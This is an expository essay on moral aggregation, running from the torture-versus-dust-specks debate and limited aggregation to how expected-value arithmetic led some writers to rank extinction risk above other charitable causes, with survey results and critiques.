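For example, suppose a claim against death has a strength of 100, a claim against being permanently bedridden 60, and a claim against a headache 0.01. To be relevant, a claim must be at least a tenth as strong as its strongest competitor. The claims of two people who would otherwise be bedridden add up to 120, so the rescuer should help them and let one person die. The claims of a million people with headaches would add up to 10,000, but none of them reaches the cutoff of 10, so the rescuer should save the life.

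A speck would surely fall below any such cutoff when someone else faces torture. But the rule is about whom to help, while Yudkowsky asked which outcome is worse. Someone could agree with him that the specks are worse and still think a rescuer ought to spare the torture victim. Temkin applies the idea of relevance to outcomes, so his version contradicts Yudkowsky, but it also leads him to question whether "worse than" is transitive.

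In *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize* (2017), Voorhoeve proposes counting a person's claim only if we could sympathise with their wish to put it ahead of the strongest competing claim. We can sympathise with someone who would rather keep the use of their legs than save a stranger's life, but not with someone who would let a stranger be tortured for 50 years to avoid a speck of dust. *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* finds a similar emphasis on the personal perspective in several other accounts of why small claims should be left out.

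In *Comments on Torture vs. Dust Specks*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) answers a related objection from a reader of the 2026 post. The reader argues that we shouldn't choose torture on people's behalf, because almost anybody who knew the facts would accept a speck to spare someone torture. The blogger replies that we can consult people's fully informed wishes only if learning the facts wouldn't itself affect how well off they are. Otherwise, a couple would have a reason to stop sleeping together just because other people would find it disgusting if they knew.

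Another, simpler problem with the objection is that people's willingness to give something up out of generosity is a poor measure of how much it matters in total. A thousand neighbours might each spend ten minutes looking for a lost cat, but that doesn't show that a week of human time matters less than the cat.

### Extra options and mixed groups

Under Voorhoeve's rule, adding an option can change which of the others a rescuer should choose. In one of Tomlin's cases, a rescuer can save 10 people from severe impairment or 100 people from mild impairment. Mild impairment is relevant to severe impairment, and the rule favours saving the 100. But if the rescuer also has the option of saving one dying person, the 100 no longer count, because mild impairment isn't relevant to death. Severe impairment is relevant to death, and 10 such claims outweigh one death, so the rescuer should now save the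 10.

Kamm and Voorhoeve reply that the extra option matters because leaving someone to die to prevent mild impairments would disrespect that person, while leaving them to die to prevent severe ones would not. Tomlin finds this convincing. He also points out that cycles in what someone should choose are less troubling than cycles in the ranking of outcomes from best to worst. Suppose a utilitarian is awarding a prize, and other people would be happiest if A won, then B, then C. But C would be terribly upset to lose to A. In a choice between two candidates, the utilitarian should then pick A over B, B over C and C over A.

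Tomlin thinks the rule does much worse when people in the same group have different claims. Suppose a lifeboat crew can save either 100 people from mild impairment or 10 from severe impairment, and sets off towards the 100. The crew then learns that a dying person is with the 100 and could be saved too. If a claim counts only when it is relevant to the strongest claim in either group, the 100 mild impairments stop counting, and the 10 severe impairments outweigh the one death. The crew then has to turn around and save the 10, even though the only change is that continuing towards the 100 would also save a life.

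The alternative is to compare each claim only with the strongest claim in the other group. But suppose that saving 10 people from severe impairment is only slightly better than saving one person from death. Now add one person facing mild impairment to the dying person's group and a billion such people to the other group. The one added to the dying person's group counts, because the strongest opposing claim is a severe impairment, but the billion don't, because the strongest claim opposing theirs is a death. The rescuer may then have to switch to saving the dying person's group.

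These cases are strong objections to the exact rule but weaker objections to the idea behind it. A crew could reasonably refuse to turn around, and could conclude that step 4 needs rewriting. In *The Relevance View*, a summary of her doctoral thesis, Mann (2026) reports that she defends limited aggregation against Tomlin and develops new versions of it. She argues that when there are more than two options, we have to think of a moral reason as a reason to choose one option over one particular alternative. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, also develops a version for more complicated cases, and claims to make numbers count "without directly counting the numbers".

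### Small risks to many people

Suppose a pill cures a headache but has a one-in-a-million chance of killing the person who takes it. Many people would take it, and offering it to one patient seems fine. But if ten million people take it, about ten will die. Supporters of limited aggregation will offer the pill to everyone if they look at each person's prospects, but will withhold it if they look at what will almost certainly happen, because in their view no number of headaches can outweigh a death.

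Lazar, in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, notes that many people think saving a life matters more than preventing any number of headaches, but that preventing enough headaches matters more than removing a sufficiently small risk of death. These views are in tension because if people choose to prevent the headaches often enough, somebody will die. Lazar asks whether running these repeated risks might still be permissible. Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, argues from cases involving risk that no partially aggregative view can be adequate.

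A supporter can reply that a series of choices may be impermissible as a whole even if each one is permissible. That is fairly plausible for a doctor who sees one patient at a time, but less so for a health minister who approves the pill once for all ten million people, knowing what will happen.

Judging each person's claim by their prospects also fails to support choosing the specks. If a lottery picks the torture victim from all 3^^^3 people, each person has a stronger claim to avoid a certain speck than to avoid a tiny chance of torture, so the rule chooses torture. Limited aggregation can still favour the specks when everyone knows who the victim is, but a supporter has to explain why that knowledge should matter so much.

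### Ceilings and thresholds

Another way to choose the specks is to let every speck count but put a ceiling on their total badness. Suppose the first speck counts as *b* and each further speck counts as *r* times the one before, where *r* is slightly less than 1. The badness of *n* specks is then

*b* + *br* + *br*² + … + *br*ⁿ⁻¹ = *b*(1 − *r*ⁿ) / (1 − *r*),

which never reaches *b* / (1 − *r*). If *r* is 0.99, for example, no number of specks is as bad as 100 times the first one. This rejects the premise that each speck is as bad as it would be if nobody else got one.

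Ibrahim Dagher, a commenter on the 2026 post, defends a ceiling while putting the probability that harms simply add up at about 0.4. Bentham's Bulldog replies that if the same rule applies to torture, it implies that each further victim matters less, until torturing another person is less bad than the first speck. How soon this happens depends on how high the ceiling is:

| Ceiling, as a multiple of the first harm | Harms too small ever to outweigh one torture | Weight of the 1,000th torture victim | Weight of the millionth |
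|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Under a hundredth as bad | 0.004% of the first | Practically nothing |
| 1 million | Under a millionth as bad | 99.9% | 37% |
| 1 trillion | Under a trillionth as bad | Almost 100% | 99.9999% |

With the lowest ceiling, the thousandth torture victim hardly matters, which is a terrible result. But if the torture is as bad as 8 quadrillion specks, as a rough estimate suggests, a defender of the specks can set the ceiling at a trillion times the badness of a single harm. The thousandth victim then matters almost exactly as much as the first. However, this ceiling only prevents harms less than 8,000 times as bad as a speck from outweighing the torture, so enough bad headaches might still outweigh it. A lower ceiling could rule those out too, but it would discount torture victims sooner.

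A ceiling may also fail to capture what people who choose the specks believe. They would probably say that no number of harms, each as bad as the first speck, could outweigh torture. With a ceiling, enough harms that bad would outweigh it. The specks' total stays below torture only because later specks count for less than the first. A reply under the blogger's post suggests that every speck could be as bad as the first if the scale of value isn't linear.

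Philosophers have considered similar limits on benefits. In *Partial Aggregation for Prioritarians*, Nojoumian addresses people who think the worse off should have priority, and proposes an upper bound on the moral significance of benefits.

A LessWrong reader gave a more unusual reason for a ceiling, which is that exact duplicates of a person may not count again. There are perhaps 10^(10^20) possible human-like minds, far fewer than 3^^^3, so most of the people in Yudkowsky's example must be duplicates. Even if that is right, it doesn't help much, because the chain with cooling water needs only about 10^18,000 people.

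### Where the chain breaks

Anyone who accepts transitivity but thinks no number of specks is as bad as torture has to break the chain somewhere. The philosophers Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz showed what kind of break this requires. A harm is *strongly inferior* to a milder one if one case of it is worse than any number of cases of the milder one. It is *weakly inferior* if this is true of some number of cases, perhaps a very large one.

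If no harm in the chain is even weakly inferior to the next, then enough harms of the second kind are at least as bad as one torture, enough of the third kind are at least as bad as those, and so on. The chain is finite, so some number of specks is at least as bad as the torture. Anyone who denies that such a number exists must therefore accept that at least one harm in the chain is weakly inferior to the next. The proof assumes that any two of these outcomes can be compared.

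Bentham's Bulldog accepts that weak inferiority is enough, after a reader pointed out that the original post's requirement was too strong. But someone who accepts weak without strong inferiority must say that the value of replacing one torture with several milder harms depends on what happens to other people. If it didn't, and *k* milder harms were worse than one torture, then *mk* of them would be worse than *m* tortures, for any *m*.

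A ceiling on total harm produces weak inferiority without a dramatic jump. Suppose that each level of pain is 1% milder than the one before, that each step multiplies the number of victims by 100,000, and that *r* is 0.99. Replacing the single torture with 100,000 slightly milder ones makes the outcome about 99 times as bad. The total is now so close to its ceiling that extra victims add almost nothing, so each later step makes the outcome about 1% less bad. After 459 steps in total, the outcome is less bad than the original torture.

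In this version no step is catastrophic, but at each of the last 458 steps, which is nearly all of them, hurting 100,000 times as many people almost as badly counts as an improvement. A person who accepts this avoids a sharp break but rejects the argument's most obvious-looking premise at every one of those steps.

Others accept a sharp threshold. One reader of the 2026 post suggests the point where pain becomes unbearable and the sufferer would do anything to make it stop. Someone on LessWrong suggested the point beyond which a victim can no longer recover, which may lie between one day and 40 years of torture. These are better candidates than an arbitrary temperature because they are changes that matter to the victim.

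Bentham's Bulldog objects that whether someone can bear a pain may depend on something as trivial as the colour of the light in the room. If a different lamp made one person's pain unbearable, a threshold view would imply that changing the lamp is worse than giving any number of people a pain they can only just bear.

Avi Parrack, another commenter, points out that small changes often have large effects in nature. Each time someone warms a thimble of water slightly and adds many more molecules, the thimble holds more water, until eventually the water boils away. The blogger answers that boiling has a physical cause, while a moral threshold would simply give enormous importance to a tiny difference in pain. For the comparison to work, the jump in badness would also have to be infinite, because if pain became only a billion times worse at some point, a billion times as many milder pains would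 still match it.

However, the curve can be continuous. If *x* is the intensity of a pain, its badness could follow a formula such as *x* / (*c* − *x*), which rises smoothly and without limit as *x* approaches *c*. The writer Aaron Bergman has drawn graphs of this general kind, and Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the original post was wrong to suggest the curve must be discontinuous. But the badness is still finite just below *c* and infinite at *c*, so a very small difference in pain can matter infinitely.

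### Yudkowsky's objection to two tiers

In *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"*, Yudkowsky argues that if preventing torture had absolute priority over preventing dust specks, specks would never affect a decision. Almost everything people do slightly changes the probability that somebody will suffer something terrible. If even the smallest such change outweighed every minor harm, minor harms would matter only when the options carried exactly equal risks, which practically never happens. He credits the computer scientist Peter Norvig with a similar point about Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, whose first law is never to harm a human or allow one to come to harm. If that law had strict priority, the other two would never visibly affect the robots' behaviour.

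Yudkowsky adds that thinking takes time and effort, which people could spend on the higher tier instead. If specks were in the lower tier, it wouldn't even be worth working out which option caused fewer of them.

This is a very strong objection to an infinite difference between torture and minor harms. Dagher seems willing to accept something close to the conclusion, since he would keep a certain, slightly worse speck rather than accept an ordinary one plus a minuscule risk of torture. Bentham's Bulldog replies that Dagher should then refuse an ice cream if it raised his chance of torture at all. A commenter defending the ceiling answered that random tiny risks of torture come with similarly tiny chances of great joy. That may answer the worry about torture devices appearing out of thin air, but it's less convincing for real dangers, such as those of going out to buy the ice cream.

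A ceiling can avoid this problem. It can keep the total badness of specks finite and below that of one torture, while a small enough risk of torture is still less bad than a speck. Someone who accepts a ceiling can take the tiny risk of going outside for an ice cream, and only has to say that specks stop adding up when there are enough of them.

### Denying that "worse than" is transitive

Temkin and Rachels can accept every step of the chain because they give up transitivity. Temkin thinks almost everyone would consider fifty people with quadriplegia or severe psychosis worse than virtually any number of people with slight colds. But people trade off harms that are closer in seriousness. On his view, how the harms compare depends on which two outcomes someone is considering, so a series of sound comparisons needn't produce a single ranking.

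The standard reply is that these preferences are open to a money pump. In the chain with cooling water, someone who holds them starts at the mild end and pays a penny to go back one step, because they prefer fewer people in slightly hotter water. They do this for all 9,000 steps, until one person is in scalding water. Then they pay another penny to swap that for the mildly uncomfortable crowd, which they also prefer, so they have spent $90.01 to end up where they started.

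People with these preferences could avoid the money pump by planning ahead, as with the Allais choices. Bentham's Bulldog objects that whether they should swap one outcome for another would then depend on past trades or future options, which seems irrelevant. That objection is fair against most people who try to escape the pump this way, but weaker against Temkin, who already thinks that comparisons depend on the alternatives. The pump also shows only that people can lose money by trading on these preferences, while Temkin's claim is about which outcomes are worse.

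Giving up transitivity doesn't remove the need for a sharp break, however. The blogger credits the philosopher Theron Pummer with an argument that doesn't rely on transitivity, because it compares each level of pain directly with one torture. Enough pains just below the level of torture are worse than the torture, but no number of specks is. So there must be two neighbouring levels where enough pains at the higher level are worse than the torture, but no number at the lower level is. Temkin can say that the boundary is vague, but he still has to explain why such similar pains compare so differently with torture.

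### Distrusting intuitions about huge numbers

All of these views aim to preserve the conviction that no number of specks could be as bad as torture. Yudkowsky attributes that conviction to scope insensitivity, and several philosophers have also argued that nobody should trust intuitions about such large numbers. John Broome compares trusting them to building bridges by eye. People could judge from experience whether a log would hold, but they needed theory and calculation to build long steel spans.

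In *Against Large Number Scepticism*, Mogensen (2022) finds the case against these intuitions unconvincing, even after considering the surveys on scope insensitivity. Those surveys are good evidence that people underrate increases in number, but much weaker evidence about whether a total has a ceiling, because a correct total with a ceiling would also grow slowly once large.

In *Intuitions about large number cases* (2013), Pummer discusses a choice between two years of torture and a huge number of minute-long hangnail pains that add up to billions of years. He argues that denying the hangnails could be worse has decent intuitive support, and that this support doesn't require anyone to grasp such large numbers. Mann also defends limited aggregation against the charge that it rests on unreliable intuitions of this kind.

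Doubt about large numbers also affects the argument for torture. Yudkowsky's first step already involves a googol victims, more than anyone can picture. But the chain could instead replace each victim with ten at each step, and most people can judge that torturing ten people for almost 50 years is worse than torturing one person for a second longer than that. Later steps still compare enormous groups, so someone who distrusts intuitions about such groups has to treat each step as many separate comparisons of one person with ten. Splitting the steps up this way is legitimate only if the badness of each harm doesn't depend on how many others there are, and people who believe total badness has a ceiling reject that premise.

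The argument for torture can work without an intuitive grasp of large numbers only if it assumes independence. Someone who distrusts the intuition about 3^^^3 specks has one less reason to reject independence, but that doesn't prove it.

*Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics* raises the same doubt against limited aggregation. In its example, a show starts a few minutes late for a googol people because the stage manager was chatting. If the delay matters enormously, our intuitions about it are badly wrong, and we shouldn't trust our related intuition that rescuing a collapsed stagehand is more important than avoiding any number of such delays. If it matters very little, small harms apparently don't add up even when nobody has a stronger competing claim. The draft considers a third answer, that the importance of the delay depends on the alternatives, but describes it as baffling.

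The dilemma is a serious problem for Temkin, whose claim is about how bad outcomes are. Voorhoeve has an easier reply, because his rule is about whom to help. He can accept that the delay is an enormous loss in total and still say that no person who would wait a few minutes has a claim strong enough to compete with the stagehand's.

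## How multiplication put extinction ahead of nearer concerns

Dust specks in 3^^^3 eyes are a thought experiment, but people have used the same kind of addition to decide where real money should go. If humanity survives, far more people could live in the future than are alive now. Anyone who includes those future people in the total may conclude that preventing extinction matters more than every other cause.

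In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth could stay habitable for another billion years.

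With today's population, the first war would kill 7.92 billion people and the second would kill 80 million more, so Parfit can't have been counting only deaths. He had two kinds of loss in mind, the happiness of later generations and what they might achieve in science, art and justice. Someone who cares mainly about the achievements can agree with him without adding up lives. Parfit wasn't ranking charities. In his concluding chapter, he admits he failed to find "Theory X", a theory that could compare populations of different sizes without absurd results.

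Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, put numbers on the future. He takes the local supercluster of galaxies to have about 10^13 stars, each of which could power computers performing 10^42 operations a second. A human brain needs perhaps 10^17, so there would be room for

10^13 × 10^42 / 10^17 = 10^38

simulated people at a time. If each lives for a century, every second of delay in settling the supercluster costs about 10^29 lives. Without simulated people, and with 10 billion ordinary humans around each star, the loss is still more than ten trillion lives a second.

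Bostrom concludes that safety matters much more than speed, even though this argument seems to favor developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, and 1% of a billion years is 10 million years. For a utilitarian who wants to maximize total well-being, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Bostrom summarizes this in the maxim "Minimize existential risk!"

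Peter (2007), in a Bayesian Investor blog post also titled *Astronomical Waste*, concluded from Bostrom's paper that philanthropy should go mainly to preventing extinction on most reasonable ethical views that aren't selfish or very parochial. Bostrom's claim is more qualified. He argues that standard utilitarians should put all their efforts into reducing existential risk, but allows that people who care only about those who will exist anyway might reasonably work on poverty instead.

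### Scope neglect and the end of the world

In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) offered scope neglect as one reason so few people worry about extinction. His draft of the chapter is dated 31 August 2006, so he had probably applied the bird survey to extinction before he wrote *Scope Insensitivity*.

The chapter retells the survey and repeats the mistaken factor of 600 for the risks of drinking water. It argues that when a possible death toll rises from 10 million to 100 million, nobody becomes ten times as determined to prevent it. Yudkowsky writes that the brain "cannot multiply by 6 billion", roughly the world's population at the time. He adds that the stakes also include everyone who might one day live among the stars.

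He thinks people feel little about extinction and also think about it differently. People who would never hurt a child will say that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive. He suggests that they react to extinction as a phrase from novels and films, and forget that it includes the deaths of their own friends and family. He offers this only as an anecdotal observation, because nobody had yet done experiments on the psychology of existential risk.

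The chapter doesn't argue that poverty matters less. The closest it comes is to list possible reasons why people neglect extinction. For example, they may buy moral satisfaction more easily from other charities, or may prefer gambles that are likelier to pay off, regardless of the stakes. Yudkowsky also warns readers not to diagnose a bias in their opponents before showing that their opponents have the facts wrong. This is good advice here because scope neglect might explain why people are calm about extinction, but it isn't evidence that extinction is likely or that people who don't yet exist should count.

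### Whether people find extinction uniquely bad

Eleven years later, Schubert, Caviola and Faber ran experiments using a version of Parfit's comparison in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). In their version, the lesser catastrophe kills 80% of humanity, so that recovery would seem more plausible. They asked everyone who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst whether the gap was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead or between 80% and 100% dead. They counted people who chose the second gap as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

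| What people read about | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| 80% or 100% of people die | 23% | 19% |
| 80% or 100% of zebras die | 44% | 35% |
| 80% or 100% of people become sterile | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder about the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| People die, but any survivors' descendants reach a utopia | 77% | 67% |

The British sample had 1,251 people and the American one had 855. Without a prompt, 37% of Oxford students found extinction uniquely bad. So did 24 of the 28 people (86%) who had named existential risk as their most important cause and gave the expected ranking.

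The majority's answer in the top row isn't evidence of scope neglect. Killing 80% of 8 billion people causes 6.4 billion deaths, and killing the rest adds 1.6 billion. Someone who multiplied perfectly but counted only the living would say the first gap is four times as large as the second. The majority differ from Parfit in whether they think about later generations and how much they value them.

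The reminder roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad, probably because many people had not otherwise thought about later generations at all. Participants may also have guessed from it which answer the researchers wanted. Even after reading it, about half of the British participants and most of the Americans disagreed with Parfit. The utopia version is weaker evidence for his view because it guarantees a wonderful future, which nobody can promise in real life.

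*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) examines how people rank extinction against other problems. When asked about extinction alone, 63% of one American sample agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. But when another sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes.

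The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15%, so thinking it nearly impossible isn't why people didn't make it the top priority. With 8 billion people, even a 5% chance means 400 million expected deaths. Yet the median American said extinction would have to be 30% likely before it should be the top priority.

Coleman and colleagues then tried teaching people to multiply. Some of the 568 Americans in this experiment spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to calculate expected value, using examples such as an unlikely volcanic eruption. Of those trained, 85% solved at least two of three practice problems, and the researchers told them to use the method for the remaining questions. The trained participants gave extinction no more priority than untrained participants did, though they thought it less likely, with a median estimate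 of 5% compared with 12%.

In another experiment, half of the 1,000 participants first considered a risk to a city of one million. This lowered the chance of extinction they thought would justify making it the top priority, from a median of 20% to 9.5%. But it too had no detectable effect on how they ranked extinction against other issues.

So teaching people arithmetic doesn't seem to be enough to change their priorities. But the experiments don't show that people would reject the argument for putting extinction first if they considered all of it. Most participants thought that society could reduce the risk, but the researchers didn't ask in detail how much participants expected more spending to achieve. They also didn't closely measure how much more participants cared about people already alive than about people not yet born.

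### With and without future people

A programme that cut the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save, on average, 80 million of the 8 billion people alive today (0.01 × 8 billion). This doesn't count anyone in the future.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom calculates the value of a small reduction in extinction risk. He takes Parfit's figure of a billion years of habitable Earth, assumes that the planet could support at least a billion people throughout, and gets at least 10^16 future lives of normal length. Reducing the risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10^−8, is then worth at least 10^16 × 10^−8 = 10^8, or 100 million, lives.

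Suppose malaria nets save one life for every $5,000. The table shows the most that each cut in risk could cost before spending the same money on nets would save more people.

| Cut in extinction risk | Living people saved | Worth paying up to | With 10^16 future lives | Worth paying up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One percentage point | 80 million | $400 billion | 100 trillion | $500 quadrillion |
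| A thousandth of a point | 80,000 | $400 million | 100 billion | $500 trillion |
| A millionth of a point | 80 | $400,000 | 100 million | $500 billion |

A donor who ignores future people should still fund work on extinction if it can cut the risk by a percentage point for less than $400 billion. But if $1 million cuts the risk by only a millionth of a percentage point, that donor should choose the nets, which would save 200 people instead of 80. Only someone who counts future people can say that extinction comes first almost no matter how small the effect is.

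Bostrom agrees with this in his 2003 paper. If nobody alive today will live to benefit from settling space, he writes, 6 billion people would each lose about 40 years of life in an extinction. He calls that a large disaster "in the same big ballpark" as poverty, hunger and disease, and says that someone who counts only existing people would have to work out where they personally could do the most good.

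Counting only people alive today can still justify very large spending. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million at which American policymakers value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. Jones also points out that the United States gave up about 4% of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. However, $100,000 is the value of removing the whole 1% risk, so how much society should spend depends on how far the spending would reduce that risk.

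### Lives per dollar

Anna Salamon, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, made that second estimate at its 2009 Singularity Summit. According to The New Atlantis (2009), whose reporter found the talk underwhelming, she used a 7% risk from AI and about 7 billion lives at stake in her calculation, and ended by calling for funding for AI research and the institute. Salamon stated on one slide that $100 of funding would save about 800 lives.

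That is eight lives per dollar. With 7 billion people at stake, about $9 million would cut the risk by a percentage point, and about $61 million would remove the entire 7% if later dollars worked as well as the first. Salamon told the audience not to trust the calculation too much, and to redo it more carefully if the stakes might be high. But she also said the bargain seemed robust, and that the figure might be about ten times lower on a more gradual path to advanced AI. When critics later quoted the number without the warning, a colleague disagreed that it was robust. Salamon accepted this and said her estimate had fallen but was still high.

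*Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, a LessWrong post, makes a similar calculation. It supposes that AI poses a 10% risk and that 100 good papers, at $100,000 each, would persuade 30% of AI researchers to take safety seriously. Each dollar then reduces the risk by

0.1 × 0.3 / (100 × 100,000) = 3 × 10^−9.

The post counts only the 7 billion people then alive and calculates a little over two lives per dollar, but the correct answer is 21. The writer was "instantly suspicious of the model" even at two. Both this estimate and Salamon's would be high even without counting future people, because they depend on generous guesses about how much a small amount of money can achieve.

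The same way of thinking appeared in appeals for donations. In *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*, from December 2010, Michael Anissimov addressed readers interested in "optimal philanthropy", which he explained as maximising the expected benefit to humanity per dollar. Two donors had offered to match gifts to the institute. One reader gave $2,700, the entire balance of their bank account (they had other savings), and others argued about whether this was wise. The appeal doesn't mention poverty, but a commenter observed that anyone who thought it a good idea to give the institute $10,000 must already believe that this did much more good than saving a child's life in a poor country. The commenter was not convinced that it would. In another fundraising thread the next year, a reader said they would donate to the institute if the figure of eight lives per dollar was true.

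Readers also used Yudkowsky's essays to defend this ranking of causes. In August 2010, a commenter on the charity evaluator GiveWell's blog advised someone who favoured present causes to read the posts collected under "Shut up and multiply", especially *Circular Altruism*. But that essay is about rescues and dust specks, and gives no reason to count people who may never exist.

80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks* argues for putting survival first with much less arithmetic. As long as civilisation exists, it can solve its other problems later, but after extinction it can't solve anything. This is a good reason to give survival special weight, but it doesn't show how much, because later solutions also come too late for a child who dies of malaria this year.

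### Five premises about the future

The larger sum, with 10^16 future lives, depends on five premises:

1. Making a good life possible is worth about as much as saving one.
2. A life counts the same whenever somebody lives it.
3. People can lower the risk of extinction, and humanity will then last for a very long time.
4. Survival is good on balance.
5. The value of the future is proportional to the number of people in it.

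On a *person-affecting* view, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody. Extinction would be terrible for the 8 billion people it killed, but someone who is never born loses nothing. In *Debating myself on whether "extra lives lived" are as good*, GiveWell co-founder Karnofsky writes a dialogue between a utilitarian and a non-utilitarian version of himself. The utilitarian compares preventing 10,000 deaths today with a tiny cut in extinction risk that would give 100 million people a life. The non-utilitarian replies that raising the odds of somebody's existence doesn't benefit them.

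The utilitarian's best answer uses three possible worlds, with quality of life scored out of ten:

- A has 5 billion people at 8.
- B has 5 billion people at 8.1 and another 5 billion at 7.
- C has 10 billion people at 8.

B seems better than A, because the first 5 billion are slightly better off and the others still have fairly good lives. C seems better than B, because half the people gain a lot and the rest lose very little. By transitivity, C is better than A, although the only difference between them is that C has more people. Someone who thinks adding people is neither good nor bad has to reject one of these steps.

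Karnofsky's utilitarian also points out that nearly everyone thinks it is good to prevent lives of terrible suffering. If miserable lives count against a future but happy lives count for nothing, extinction is better than a future with a 99% chance of a flourishing civilisation and a 1% chance of a dystopia. His opponent doesn't accept this argument, and raises an equally awkward implication of the utilitarian's view. If enough extra lives can outweigh anything, then a world with 10^18 people in agony and a vast number whose lives are barely worth living must be better than one with 10^18 happy people.

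Neither side wins. Karnofsky says these arguments alone would lead him to spend a chunk of $1 billion on existential risk, but probably not most of it. He thinks AI risk deserves attention anyway because it is very large and very neglected, and that it would deserve attention even if estimates of how many people it affects were much lower.

Bostrom has another reply for people with person-affecting views. He thinks it would be overconfident to assign less than a 1% chance that some people alive today will live long enough to benefit from settling space. A 1% chance of living for a billion years is worth 10 million years in expectation, compared with the 40 years that extinction would otherwise take from each person. But someone who argues this way must also care about speed, since people who die of old age before the technology arrives won't benefit. On this view, delaying AI or other technology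 to make it safer has a serious drawback, which Bostrom's utilitarian can almost ignore.

Economists often discount future benefits, giving them less weight the later they come. With a discount of 1% a year and a constant population, the whole future is worth only about as much as a hundred years without discounting. Extinction would then still be a huge disaster, but other causes could compete with it for priority.

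Bostrom says that some discounting does not change his conclusion, but whether he is right depends on when the huge population arrives. If his 10^38 lives a century began 1,000 years from now, the first century of them would still be worth more than 10^33 lives today at a discount of 1% a year. If they began in 10,000 years, the first century would be worth less than one life. The usual objection to discounting lives is that it is wrong in itself. At 1% a year, one death today would matter more than 20,000 deaths 1,000 years from now, which is very hard to defend to the people who will be alive then.

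An attempt to prevent extinction could make it more likely, as a commenter on GiveWell's blog worried in 2010. It is also impossible to measure an effect as small as a millionth of a percentage point.

Even a successful effort might not secure all 10^16 lives. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad argues that estimates like Bostrom's are inflated, partly because of how they treat risk that accumulates over time. Suppose a billion people live on Earth and the chance of extinction is 1% in every century. Humanity would last about another 100 centuries on average, so surviving this century would be worth around 10^11 lives, and cutting this century's risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth about 1,000 lives instead of 100 million. Expecting anything like 10^16 lives requires believing that the risk will fall to about one in 10 million per century.

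Supporters can reply that the present is unusually dangerous, and that humanity will be much safer once it learns to control its new technologies or spreads to other planets. That may be true, but the value of a donation today then depends on a prediction about the next ten million centuries.

**Whether survival is good.** A long future could be miserable. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, examines what this possibility implies for *longtermism*, the view that the most urgent priorities are to secure a long future for humanity and to improve the lives in it. His model has four possible futures, valued in years of extremely happy human life. The last column is for a cautious chooser who weighs chances by their squares, as in the earlier examples of Buchak's theory.

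| Future | Value | Probability | Share of expected value | Share for a cautious chooser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | 10^14 | 10^9 |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10^11 | About 99% | 10^11 | 10^11 |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% | 100 | 200 |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | −10^12 | −2 × 10^12 |

Pettigrew then imagines a donation that makes extinction less likely by 1 in 100,000 and raises the chances of the other three futures in proportion. In expected value, it adds about a billion years of happy life, while the same money might save a hundred children and add about 7,000 years. For the cautious chooser, however, the miserable future outweighs everything else, so the donation makes things worse, and hastening extinction would count as an improvement.

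Pettigrew doesn't recommend this. He expects many people to take the result as a reason to reject longtermists' theory of value or their exclusive focus on consequences, and he stays neutral about which lesson to draw. The result is also very sensitive to the probability of the miserable future, which nobody knows. With squared weights, if that probability were below about 1 in 100 million, the cautious chooser would instead want to prevent extinction. The strongest practical lesson is probably that making a terrible future less likely may matter as much as making a long one more likely.

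Pettigrew's argument needs a reason for using a cautious rule on other people's behalf. He suggests that the rule should reflect how the people affected feel about risk, and most people are cautious. This reason works less well for extinction than for choices affecting people who will exist anyway, because different futures contain different people. In Schubert and colleagues' first survey, Americans expected the future to be about as good as the present, and those who expected it to be better thought extinction was worse than others did.

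Bostrom's argument requires proportionality, meaning that a person's welfare doesn't count for less because many other people are also happy. Yudkowsky relies on the same assumption. Bostrom adds that his argument needs only some significant part of value to add up in this way.

People who limit the total badness of dust specks can also limit the value of the future. If no number of future lives could be worth more than a trillion lives today, cutting extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at most 10,000 lives, rather than 100 million. Parfit objects to views that limit the value of happy lives but not the badness of suffering. On such a view, any world with a small fraction of people in agony becomes bad once it is large enough, however happy everyone else is. Limiting both avoids this, but it makes additional victims count for less, as it does with torture.

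### The choice between two buttons

Émile Torres, who cited Yudkowsky's preference for torture as a sign of where this kind of reasoning leads, also describes a choice between two buttons. One saves a billion living people from electrocution, and the other reduces the probability of an existential catastrophe by a barely noticeable amount. Torres says that for Bostrom, the second button is the obvious choice.

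Torres's evidence is a passage from Bostrom's 2013 paper, which estimates that the future could hold 10^54 years of simulated human life. Even if that estimate has only a 1% chance of being correct, Bostrom writes, cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. (His figures give a result more than a billion times larger.) Torres also objects that Bostrom's 2002 work called the worst disasters so far "mere ripples" from the perspective of humanity as a whole, though Bostrom acknowledged that they were tragic for the people affected.

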